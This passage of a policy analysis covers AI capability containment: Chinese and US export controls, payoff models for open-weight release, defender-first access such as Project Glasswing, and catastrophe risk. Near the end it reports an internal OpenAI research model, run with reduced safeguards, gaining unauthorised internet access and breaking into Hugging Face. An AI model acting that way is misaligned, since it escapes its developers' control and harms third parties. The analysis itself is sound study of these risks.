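| The developer runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence available |
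| The developer installs the model on other machines abroad | Export licence needed |
| The developer publishes the technology as open source | Automatic licence, almost immediate |
| The technology is already public | Outside the controls |

Exempting online access makes some sense, because the developer keeps the weights and can ban a customer who misuses the model. The automatic licence for open release is a much larger gap. A company could file a form, publish its weights and permanently lose control of them. But the filing would warn officials of each release, and they could later make the licence harder to get. *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), a column in The Straits Times, interprets the draft as Beijing showing that it can stop the flow of open models, though it isn't doing so.

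Protecting China's industry is clearly another motive. The draft also covers solar panels and new medicines, and Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics, told Global Times that updating the list helps keep cutting-edge technologies from being "cherry-picked". The ministry promises in *Commerce Ministry Spokesperson Answers Questions on the Export Catalogue* (2026) to take technologies off the list once they are no longer advanced. Removing them makes sense for protecting a lead but not for preventing harm, since an outdated malicious-code generator can still damage a hospital that hasn't updated its software.

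Officials had considered going further. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* describes private talks that began in June, with options ranging from simple registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), Reuters reported in July that the authorities had discussed limits on foreign access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, and that the limits might cover unreleased models. Companies warned that tighter rules would slow innovation and reduce the use of Chinese models abroad, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*. The October draft is much closer to what the companies wanted than to the strictest option.

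Public consultation closed on 15 November, and China's Ministry of Commerce had announced no final list by early December. Meanwhile, an interim rule in its *Announcement No. 48* (2026) requires exporters to register before they sell a listed technology to a foreigner, license it for use abroad or transfer control of its owner to a foreign entity. They must name the recipient, the country and the intended use. Registration doesn't block transfers by itself, but it gives the government a record of where the technology goes, which it would need for stricter controls later.

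China has good reason to refuse to give up hacking models altogether as long as the United States has better ones. AsiaOne reports that the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model worried Beijing and led Chinese companies to try to build their own versions. If fear is China's main motive, the value of keeping the capability (V in the earlier payoff model) would fall once American developers verifiably stopped, and China might then comply without payment. A wish to protect a lead would instead give China a reason to keep the capability. The United States hasn't offered to stop, and until it does, nobody can tell which motive is stronger.

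### The United States wants to stay ahead

President Donald Trump told reporters in September, "Whoever wins with AI wins" (ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). A government that believes this has little reason to give up a capability just because its rival has done so. It would gain most by being the only one to have the capability, so the payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma.

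In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Trump's treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, argues that American laboratories must stay ahead as the best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers were already using. A lead can help defenders repair software in time, but it does not take dangerous models away from anyone. It also commits the United States to building more capable models for as long as China keeps trying to catch up.

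The main American tool is control over chips, which the government has both tightened and loosened within a year. IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes how the government reopened a route for selling Nvidia's H200 to China in January 2026. In November Bessent said the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese customers had ordered few because China was trying to build its own.

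That month the Commerce Department also tightened the rules. Chinese developers had been renting American chips in data centres outside China, so they could get computing power without importing or smuggling chips. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, an analysis published on 2 December, explains that the new rule closes this loophole. The rule also requires licences for five countries, mostly in South-East Asia, from which chips are especially likely to be diverted.

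Rhodium Group estimated the ratio of U.S. computing power to that of Chinese companies under two policies. In the first, Washington lets Chinese companies rent chips through large American cloud providers. In the second, it enforces limits on renting and smuggling and stops H200 sales.

| American policy | Ratio in 2027 | In 2030, if China's chip production grows slowly | In 2030, if it grows quickly |
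|---|---|---|---|
| Rental through American companies | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

By 2030, China's own chip production matters as much as American policy. Strict enforcement leaves the same fivefold gap if China makes many chips as the lenient policy does if it makes few. China has enough computing power to train dangerous models in all of these cases. Its developers have already built models that can attack simulated networks, and the number of chips needed to match any fixed level of ability keeps falling. The controls can delay China's next capability without removing those it already has.

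Americans disagree about how strictly to control chip sales to China. Rhodium Group says Anthropic and other supporters of strict controls believe the United States has limited time to use its advantage in chips. They want the country to slow its own development for safety, but think it can do so only if China slows down too. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until he resigned in November, argues that tighter controls would push China to become self-sufficient sooner. Both sides have a commercial stake, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and Nvidia sells chips. Neither proposes that the United States give up its most capable models.

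Some members of Congress support tighter controls. In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let officials control chip rentals as they control exports. Another bill, the Chip Security Act, would require advanced chips to have a way to verify their location. Both would also help enforce a global ban, but they restrict foreigners' use of American chips without limiting what American companies can train.

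American policy on open weights adds another difficulty. The government's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 encouraged companies to release open models, partly because other countries might otherwise build on Chinese ones. This serves American influence, since a developer in Kenya may well prefer an American model if it is equally good. But a criminal can use a model from either country, so restricting a Chinese model doesn't reduce the danger if American companies release a comparable one.

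### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

When China's president, Xi Jinping, visited Washington in September, the two governments set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for telling each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which commit the two sides only to "exchange views on risks and benefits". The White House called the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and announced that China had agreed to it, but the Chinese text kept "AI".

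The incident channel could still be valuable. If an AI agent run by an American company accidentally broke into a Chinese power company, China might mistake this for a military attack, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 for similar reasons. It helped them communicate in a crisis but did not limit either side's weapons.

On 10 November, Bessent set out further plans for the US and China, which he expected to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report. This matters for containment because two governments can't ban a level of hacking ability together unless they measure it in the same way. But Trump had said at the September summit that he was reluctant to add new safeguards because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

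Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen later in November. Bessent reported afterwards that they had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI. He first said the promise covered "any military decisions", then that it covered the launch of a "major military operation". The second description is much narrower and might not include an AI agent that quietly breaks into a rival's networks. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

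The two governments probably found this easy to agree on because generals don't want to lose control of their forces. Each side would gain by keeping the promise even if the other broke it, at least for major operations. Giving up a useful model is harder, and neither government has promised to stop training more dangerous models, keep weights private, admit inspectors or refrain from using AI to hack the other. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also see AI as a way to compete, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

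### Could they at least keep it from criminals?

A narrower agreement would let both governments keep their hacking models while stopping companies from publishing similar ones. It would prevent some crime in both countries, but each would lose the sales and influence that open models bring.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the United States and China each have a company ready to publish a model that is good at hacking. Once either model is public, criminals everywhere can use it, and the attacks cost each country 10. Publishing brings a country 3 in sales and influence if both companies publish, and 6 if only its own does. Each country's result is then:

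| | The other country withholds | The other country publishes |
|---|---|---|
| It withholds | 0 | −10 |
| It publishes | 6 − 10 = −4 | 3 − 10 = −7 |

A country does better to withhold if the other country does. If the other publishes, the harm has already happened, so a country may as well publish too and take its share of the business. This is a coordination game, and a country should withhold if it thinks there is at least a 43 per cent chance that the other will.

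If the attacks do only 4 in harm to each country, publishing alone brings a net gain of 2, compared with 0 from joint restraint. Publishing is also better if the other country publishes, so both publish and each ends up at −1. The coordination game becomes a prisoner's dilemma once the harm falls below the benefit of 6 that a country gets from publishing alone.

Both governments currently act as if the harm from open hacking models were below that point. China's draft would give open releases an automatic licence, and the American plan encouraged them. One serious attack could change their judgement, which is another reason to have an incident channel. A model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon is probably above that point already, because the possible harm is far greater and few customers would pay for the skill. An agreement to keep such models private therefore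 looks easier to reach than one on hacking models.

Filtering could also reduce what a country gives up through restraint. If a company can remove a dangerous skill and still publish a useful model, its country keeps most of the sales and influence. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it removed too little of the model's hacking skill to show whether the approach can work for hacking.

Adding suppliers makes coordination harder, because each country has to trust all the others, and one release is enough to give criminals the model.

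### Why companies give weights away

Three days after announcing Kimi K3 in July, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because it didn't have enough computing power to serve them. Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, explains that publishing the weights made commercial sense because other companies could then run the model on their own machines, which spread it much further than Moonshot could have alone. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Krywko that Moonshot could still earn money from subscriptions and from developers who pay to use its own service.

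American chip controls make publishing weights more attractive to Chinese companies. Chan doesn't think the controls fully explain why these companies do it, but a company that can't buy enough chips has more to gain from letting others run its models on their own. So the controls, which were meant to hold back Chinese AI, may also have encouraged Chinese developers to release models in a form that nobody can recall.

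Open release can also help a company compete with richer rivals. A customer might choose a slightly weaker model that it can run privately, adapt and keep permanently. Companies with the best models have less need to offer this. OpenAI and Google publish some weights but keep their most capable models closed. If Moonshot took the lead, it might do the same, and it would then lose very little by following its stated policy of not extending the frontier of hacking ability with open weights.

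Like Moonshot, the French company Mistral publishes weights, and it appeals to European customers who don't want to depend on American providers. Amazon rents out computing power on a huge scale, so it can profit from an open model whenever customers run it on Amazon's machines. The three companies answer to the Chinese, French and American governments. If China alone stopped open releases, Mistral and Amazon would gain some of Moonshot's customers, and each would have a stronger reason to keep publishing.

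A company like Moonshot may not stop releasing its weights even if everyone else promises to stop, because joint restraint would leave it worse off. If every developer kept its weights private, Moonshot would lose its main advantage over companies with more chips. Its position therefore differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone gains from joint restraint. It also bears almost none of the damage when a criminal in another country misuses its model. It would have to be forced or compensated, and its government can do either. The compensation could be computing power, which would let the company serve its own customers without giving the weights away. For a Chinese company, that might require the United States to relax the controls it has just tightened.

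Closed developers, by contrast, risk losing ground to rivals if they slow down. ABC News reports that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown while warning that Chinese companies might pull ahead. OpenAI's Sam Altman also slowed his company's work and wrote that no competitive pressure from American rivals "should justify recklessness". These statements fit a coordination game, in which both companies would rather slow down together than race, but they are weak evidence of how long either would wait if a rival carried on. Both companies also make their money from the capabilities they would be giving up, so a temporary slowdown is much easier for them to accept than a permanent ban.

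### Middle powers want a supplier they can't lose

Most countries have too few advanced chips to train a frontier model, but many could run one, and their companies and public services increasingly depend on models from abroad. These countries fear that a foreign government will cut off their access. A Fudan University analysis describes the United States as moving towards a worldwide licensing system in which a country might need White House approval to train its own frontier models. A Chinese university has an interest in describing American policy this way, but China's draft could create a similar dependence on Beijing, since startups and research institutes around the world now rely on Chinese open models.

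Some countries are building their own AI models. Swiss public universities released an open model called Apertus in 2025, and South Korea has paid several teams of companies to develop national models. Neither effort began as a weapons project. A government that develops its own model to run its hospitals and tax offices may still resist a global limit on training, because the limit would leave it dependent on whoever trained the last models allowed.

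Open weights are the cheaper way to insure against losing access to AI. Once a ministry has downloaded a model, no foreign government can withdraw it. Middle powers want that assurance, though it worries supporters of containment.

China is offering potential holdouts an alternative to American suppliers. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* describes a new Chinese-led body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, with 29 founding signatories and headquarters in Shanghai. It aims to help poorer countries build up their AI, and no major Western democracy has joined. Xie and Huang say China's export rules would make it easier to send technology to members. A country with such an offer has less to fear from American trade penalties, so any agreement that relied on those penalties could be weaker.

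For most middle powers, deciding whether to accept limits on AI looks more like a coordination game than a prisoner's dilemma. They want reliable access to useful models more than they want the most dangerous capabilities, so they would gain little by holding out if the leading states offered that access and kept to the same limits. States that gave up nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty accepted a similar bargain, in return for promised help with civilian nuclear energy.

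Such a promise has to last for decades, however, and recent US and Chinese policy gives middle powers little reason to rely on one. The United States reopened H200 sales to China in January and tightened its rules on rented chips in November. China promoted open models for years and then proposed a licensing system that could restrict them. After seeing these changes, a government may prefer to keep a copy of the weights.

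## What does ongoing control achieve, and when is it the better aim?

Many of the states and companies that can build dangerous models want to keep them, but governments can still make those models harder for others to get. Customer checks, secured model weights and export restrictions delay the people who want a dangerous capability, raise its cost and give everyone else time to prepare, though they don't eliminate the capability.

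### What a delay is worth

Suppose control keeps each new hacking capability from criminals until six months after the first company has it. A bank that needs four months to strengthen its systems is ready in time. A hospital that needs 15 months is vulnerable for nine months instead of 15. An organisation that does nothing until the first attack suffers the same damage six months later.

Making dangerous capabilities harder to obtain stops some attackers altogether. A spy agency may be able to steal a model's weights, but a teenager who would have downloaded them for free probably can't.

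In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) urge governments to prepare for AI capabilities that will spread anyway. They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of spread. For hacking, police can deter attackers, companies can repair software flaws, and hospitals can keep backups that let them recover quickly. They argue that limiting which models exist and who gets them becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones. They offer adaptation as a complement to such limits.

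Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, goes further in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, arguing that governments should rely on "adaptation buffers" because this is more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to stop capabilities from spreading. The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Helen Toner* describes a buffer as the time society has to adapt after someone first demonstrates a capability, usually at high cost. This buffer exists even without any policy, because the first model to reach a new level is expensive to build. As training costs fall, a government trying to stop the spread would have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of computers, which supports her point about authoritarianism.

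Adaptation works only if a defence exists and people can put it in place before the buffer runs out. Companies can often repair a software flaw within weeks. The fastest Covid-19 vaccines took about eleven months from publication of the virus's genome to first authorisation in a Western country, and well over a million people had died by then. If a model helped someone make a more lethal virus, a buffer of four to seven months would be too short to develop a vaccine, and nobody would know in advance which virus to prepare for. More general defences, such as better ventilation and stocks of masks, could be ready beforehand, but they would prevent only some of the deaths.

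### Whom does withholding a model delay?

Control can also delay the wrong people. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models a company's decision whether to release an AI system it has built that is useful for both attack and defence. If the company withholds it, other people look for a substitute that is good enough for the same job. They might steal a model, build one, train one on a leading model's answers or download a foreign one.

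Commey assumes that each group has a constant chance of finding a substitute in any short period. If the group's rate is λ per year, its average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance that it still has nothing after t years is

e^(−λt)

He gives capable adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, a rate of 0.95. Ordinary defenders, such as small companies and volunteer programmers, have a rate of 0.70, because they can't steal models and may not be able to afford the alternatives. Opportunists, who would misuse a model only if it were easy to get, have a rate close to zero.

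| Group | Average wait for a substitute | Chance of still having none after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Capable adversaries | 1.05 years | 0.39 |
| Ordinary defenders | 1.43 years | 0.50 |
| Opportunists | Very long | Close to 1 |

Releasing the model gives it to everyone at once, so release adds most for those who would otherwise have gone without it. If having the model counts as 1, then after a year release has added an average of 0.39 for capable adversaries and 0.50 for ordinary defenders, so withholding it would have held back defenders more than capable adversaries. But release adds almost 1 for opportunists, so these figures alone don't favour release.

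The comparison between adversaries and defenders is also sensitive to the assumption that the model is equally useful to both. In his main example, Commey makes the model slightly more useful for attack, which changes the gains to about 0.43 and 0.47. In another example, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but release still benefits adversaries more because the model is five times as useful to them.

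Commey chose his rates for illustration, and nobody has measured them. He also assumes that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently, which is often wrong. When Z.ai published GLM-5.3, both could download it on the same day. Withholding a model gives adversaries a head start only while they rely on routes closed to defenders, such as theft. Defenders may also lack the hardware to run a model they can download. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for running Kimi K3, which a state agency has but a small hospital doesn't.

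Commey's argument is strongest when the attacker is a state that already has an equivalent model. Withholding a similar model from the public does not hinder that state, and it may deprive the state's targets of a defence. The restriction is then worthwhile only if it prevents enough crime to outweigh that loss. This applies to any American policy on hacking models that treats China's government as the main threat, since Chinese developers already have such models.

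### When does a defender-first window work?

A company can try to help defenders without helping attackers by giving a model to selected defenders first and releasing it to the public later. The defender-first window succeeds, in Commey's terms, if those defenders put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at a rate of m per year, adversaries find substitutes at a rate of s per year, and the window lasts T years, the chance of success is

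m ÷ (m + s) × (1 − e^(−(m + s) × T))

In Commey's main example m is 2.5, so defenders take just under five months on average, and s is 0.95. A one-year window then works about 70 per cent of the time. Extending it indefinitely would raise the chance only to 72 per cent, because adversaries sometimes find a substitute first however long the company waits. If defenders need two years on average and adversaries three months, a one-year window works 11 per cent of the time. A company that wants a better chance should therefore focus on helping defenders work faster, since lengthening the window soon adds little.

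Commey compares this policy with three others by weighing the benefits of access against the harm from attacks and the disadvantage of being unable to recall a released model. Each policy came out best in some of the 2,048 combinations of assumptions he tried.

| Policy | When it tends to do best | Share of combinations in which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled access, with no public release | Misuse would be severe and capable adversaries are slow to find substitutes | 18% |
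| Defender-first window, then public release | Misuse would be high, but many defenders need the model | 31% |
| Immediate open release with safeguards | Misuse would be moderate and wide access produces better defences | 44% |
| Immediate open release with few restrictions | Misuse would be very low | 7% |

Safeguards help even though a skilled user can remove them, because many casual users won't bother to. But when hardly anyone would misuse the model, safeguards mainly get in the way of legitimate work, and the least restricted release is the better choice.

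The percentages depend on the range of assumptions Commey tried, so they aren't probabilities. Controlled access came out ahead in 8 per cent of combinations with a narrower range and 32 per cent with a wider one. The value he assigned to the general benefits of open models affected the results at least as much as how quickly adversaries found substitutes. Two people could therefore agree on all the security evidence and still prefer different policies.

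A company's interests may also differ from society's. Commey points out that a company selling access to a closed model profits from restriction whether or not the restriction makes anyone safer.

### How long did Project Glasswing's window last?

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the clearest test so far of giving defenders access to a dangerous capability before attackers have it. On 7 April 2026, about 50 organisations got access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, announced about 150 more in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It also said that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would probably need such tools. The programme had therefore reached well under 1 per cent of them.

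A week later Anthropic launched Fable 5, which anyone could use, and Mythos 5, which was only for Glasswing partners, according to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Within days the American government barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from both models, and the company suspended access. The government relaxed the controls about two weeks later (Fortune, 2026). Until then, a measure meant to protect security also kept Glasswing partners from using the strongest defensive model. In August Anthropic began scanning customers' code with Mythos 5 and sharing the results without giving them direct access to the model, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026).

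The length of the window depends on what counts as a comparable model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out in the same month as Mythos Preview, and some people pointed out that GPT-5.5's launch had caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the two models looked similar partly because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview. The version that partners received was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting known flaws, with a 90 per cent range of 3 to 13 months, while GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. UK AISI and CAISI reported that by late July four publicly released closed models had completed the 32-step network attack that Mythos Preview was the first to finish. The open-weight GLM-5.3 roughly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits about five months after Mythos Preview's launch. In June, Anthropic had expected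 many other companies to catch up within 6 to 12 months.

So the window lasted about three and a half months if we count a closed model with safeguards, or about five months if we count only open-weight models. The five-month figure matters more for crime, because the public versions of closed models block many attack requests.

### What did the defenders fix?

Anthropic reported on 22 May that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model.

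Progress was much slower on open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers by then, and they had fixed 75. Fixes took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked the company to report flaws more slowly. Most of the reports were less than 90 days old, so more fixes were likely to follow.

The later figures are disappointing. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), an analysis by a security company, counts 37,966 suspected flaws in Anthropic's public record by 2 November, of which 217 were marked as fixed. Over the previous two months, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 suspected flaws and only 15 fixes. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that another 4,866 valid flaws had been sent to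 maintainers but not yet fixed. About 4 per cent of reported flaws therefore had a recorded fix.

The record undercounts what Glasswing achieved. It appears to cover only Anthropic's scans of open-source projects, and the 271 fixes in Firefox alone exceed its total. VulnCheck itself found 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws that it could credit to Anthropic, more than twice the number marked as fixed. Maintainers also sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) objects that Anthropic asks people to trust its results without releasing the details, which makes it hard for outsiders to determine how much Glasswing achieved.

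Some of the reported flaws weren't real. The lead maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports and had assessed 34 by early November. He rejected 19, confirmed six as minor and left nine undecided. Curl is among the most thoroughly checked programs, so other projects probably have more real flaws to find. Anthropic said in October that it had checked only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 suspected flaws because it lacked the people to check the rest.

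VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws, and takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. The low count could equally mean that defenders fixed the flaws in time. But attackers ignore the great majority of known flaws, whoever finds them, so the count is weak evidence for either view.

Organisations fix flaws much faster in software they control. Anthropic released a security tool based on Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model already on general sale, and customers used the tool to fix more than 2,100 flaws in the first three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference mainly to code ownership, since a company can change its own software without waiting for a volunteer.

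Commey's formula can be applied to a case where adversaries take five months on average to find a substitute and the window also lasts five months. A company that needs one month on average to find and repair a flaw then has an 83 per cent chance of finishing in time, while a volunteer project that needs ten months has a 26 per cent chance. Paying more people to check reports and write repairs would probably have helped such projects more than keeping Mythos Preview private for longer.

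Epoch AI's findings suggest that controlling Mythos Preview hindered defenders less than it might seem. The model was clearly better than its predecessors at exploiting flaws, but it is uncertain how much better it was at finding them, because Glasswing also funded far more searching. Defenders mostly need to find flaws, and ordinary models were already good at that. Anthropic mainly held back the ability to turn a flaw into an attack, although defenders also use that ability to check which flaws are real.

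### Does restriction drive users out of sight?

*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that people who lose access to monitored models keep using AI through unapproved tools, smuggled chips or foreign providers, so the authorities see less of what they do.

The paper supports this with three kinds of evidence. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 per cent suspected or had evidence that their organisation's employees were using banned public AI tools. And free programs let people run compressed models on home computers, where no provider can monitor how they are used.

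This evidence is indirect. The smuggling shows that buyers evade controls on chips, but not that restricting a model sends its users elsewhere. The employees were breaking their employers' rules, probably mostly for ordinary office work, and they used commercial services whose providers could still watch for misuse. Home use of open models might be just as common if there were no restrictions, because it is cheap and private.

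A more direct example comes from July 2026, when an autonomous AI agent broke into the model-sharing website Hugging Face. Commey recounts that the company's security team tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker using commercial models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team then finished the analysis by running the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Safeguards on closed models had therefore moved a user, here the victim of the attack, to a system that no provider could monitor. One incident can't show how often this happens. Commey suggests that providers prepare an emergency service for identified security teams, or that those teams keep a vetted model ready on their own machines.

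Restricting a model can drive users to another only if a comparable one is available. When no open model could match Mythos Preview, a criminal whom Anthropic refused had no equivalent to download. GLM-5.3 is now an equivalent for building exploits, so the same refusal achieves less. The argument that restriction drives users out of sight therefore gets stronger as open models catch up, and is weakest for the newest capabilities. How many users leave also depends on what access the restriction still allows. *The Open-Weight Paradox* accepts that monitored cloud services with subsidised access would keep more people in view, though not those set on avoiding oversight.

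### Would global containment ever pay an eradication dividend?

Containing an AI capability globally would save little or nothing on later controls, because someone could always train another model. Inspectors would still have to track chips and watch for banned research.

An invented example shows how much the dividend matters. Suppose moderate control of a capability costs the world $20 billion a year and global containment costs $60 billion, with future costs discounted at 3 per cent a year.

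| Policy | Cost in today's money |
|---|---|
| Moderate control for ever | $667 billion |
| Containment for ten years, after which all spending can stop | $512 billion |
| Containment for ever | $2,000 billion |

Containment would cost less than control and prevent more harm if it could end after ten years. Otherwise, it would cost $40 billion a year more than control indefinitely, and would be worth having only if it prevented at least that much additional harm each year on average. The figure of $60 billion a year may also be too low for later years, since inspections would get harder as training got cheaper.

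Global containment without a dividend is a form of permanent high control, which Barrett and Hoel found is never the best policy where a disease can be eradicated. Their result depends on being able to stop control once the disease is gone, so it doesn't rule out permanent high control for AI. Governments have already accepted such control for nuclear weapons. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* describes the inspectors, treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation it has taken to limit them. The essay presents this history as a warning about the burden of control, but most governments evidently consider that burden justified, given what the weapons can do.

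Adaptation may come closer than containment to producing a lasting saving, because a repaired flaw stays repaired. If software developers fixed everything that a model like Mythos Preview could exploit, nobody would need to keep models of that level from criminals, and the money spent on doing so could go elsewhere. Anthropic hopes that this will eventually give defenders "a permanent advantage". The saving would apply to one level of capability at a time, because stronger models find new flaws and programmers keep writing new code. A ban on superintelligence could also end if researchers learned how to build it safely, but the saving would then come from solving the safety problem, and the ban would only have given researchers time to do so.

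### When missing a few people is enough

The case against relying on control is strongest where one person could cause a catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes this case in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but humanity might one day draw a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. In his main example, anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

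If one person in a million wanted to use such a bomb, there would be about 8,000 of them. A police force that stopped 99 per cent would miss 80, enough to destroy many of the world's cities. Bostrom concludes that a world with such a technology could survive only with extremely effective policing and a global authority able to make every state cooperate. He doesn't claim to know that a black ball exists, and he warns that the surveillance needed to guard against one could support a tyranny.

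Control works much better against harms that grow with the number of people who have a capability. If each criminal with a hacking model does about the same damage, keeping it from 90 per cent of them prevents 90 per cent of the damage. Where one success is enough for disaster, the sums are different. If each of n holders independently has a chance p of causing a catastrophe in a year, the chance that at least one of them does is

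1 − (1 − p)^n

The table assumes, for illustration, that p is one in a thousand.

| Number of holders | Ordinary damage, compared with 10,000 holders | Chance of a catastrophe within a year | Within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

Cutting the number of people with the capability from 10,000 to 1,000 prevents nine tenths of the ordinary damage but leaves a catastrophe more likely than not within a year. Cutting it again to 100 greatly reduces both the ordinary damage and the chance of a catastrophe within a year. Strict control can therefore be valuable even if it misses a few people, provided that each of them is unlikely to succeed. But even if only ten people have the capability, the cumulative chance of a catastrophe keeps rising for as long as they have it.

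The people who get past controls may also be the most dangerous, because determined and skilled attackers are the hardest to stop. In that case p rises as n falls, and control achieves less than the table suggests. But if most people who want to kill on a huge scale lack technical skill, even modest obstacles might stop many of them.

### Hacking, biological weapons and uncontrolled AI

Most of the harm from hacking grows with the number of attackers. Criminals steal from or extort one organisation after another, victims can usually recover, and each repaired flaw reduces what the next attacker can do. Control and adaptation suit this kind of harm well. A permanent global ban would be far more burdensome and would also deprive defenders of a useful tool.

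The number of attackers matters less when a single attacker might do enormous damage. Anthropic estimates that a major attack on the software of most of the organisations it added to Glasswing in June could affect more than 100 million people. The number also matters less if one gang can run thousands of copies of a model. Extra protection for power grids, hospitals and widely shared software would reduce the danger without requiring anyone to remove hacking models from the world.

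Contagious biological weapons are closer to Bostrom's example. One successful release could start a pandemic, and the death toll would hardly depend on how many other people had the same model. A weapon that doesn't spread from person to person, such as anthrax, is less extreme because the harm is mostly limited to people exposed to the release. In either case, the attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as a model. This gives governments other places to intervene, for example by requiring companies that sell custom-made DNA to check what their customers are buying.

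Voluntary restraint by most companies is poor protection against a contagious weapon. *Beyond the binary*, by the European think tank CFG, notes that Anthropic judged in 2025 that its Opus 4 model might carry a high risk of helping people make biological and similar weapons. By July an updated version of DeepSeek's open-weight R1 had scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure help with weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous, but the public had no common test for comparing the two models' risks. CFG wants developers to publish weights only as far as they can demonstrate that it is safe. Such a rule would help with most capabilities even if some developers ignored it, but one developer ignoring it might be enough to defeat its purpose for contagious weapons.

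The case for a worldwide ban on publishing models is therefore stronger for models with this skill than for hacking models, and customers would lose less of what they want. Approved scientists could keep access through closed models, but those would still need to be guarded permanently.

An uncontrolled AI, meaning one that acts against its developers' wishes and that they can't stop, is dangerous even if nobody intends harm. The first company to have one could be a careful one that never released the weights. The attack on Hugging Face was a small example. OpenAI's investigation, which Commey summarises, found that the attack came mainly from one of its own internal research models, which it had been testing with reduced safeguards. The model gained unauthorised access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. People investigated and contained the damage, but that might be impossible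 with a far more capable system.

Restricting such a system to trusted companies would do little good, since the danger comes from the companies' own model. If one uncontrolled system could cause an irreversible catastrophe, no one could be allowed to have it until someone knew how to build it safely. People who expect early failures to be small and correctable, or expect other AI systems to help contain them, have a reason to prefer control with close monitoring inside the leading companies. The disagreement is about how much warning developers would get, and limited incidents like the one at Hugging Face can't show whether a much stronger system would also show signs of danger while it could still be stopped.
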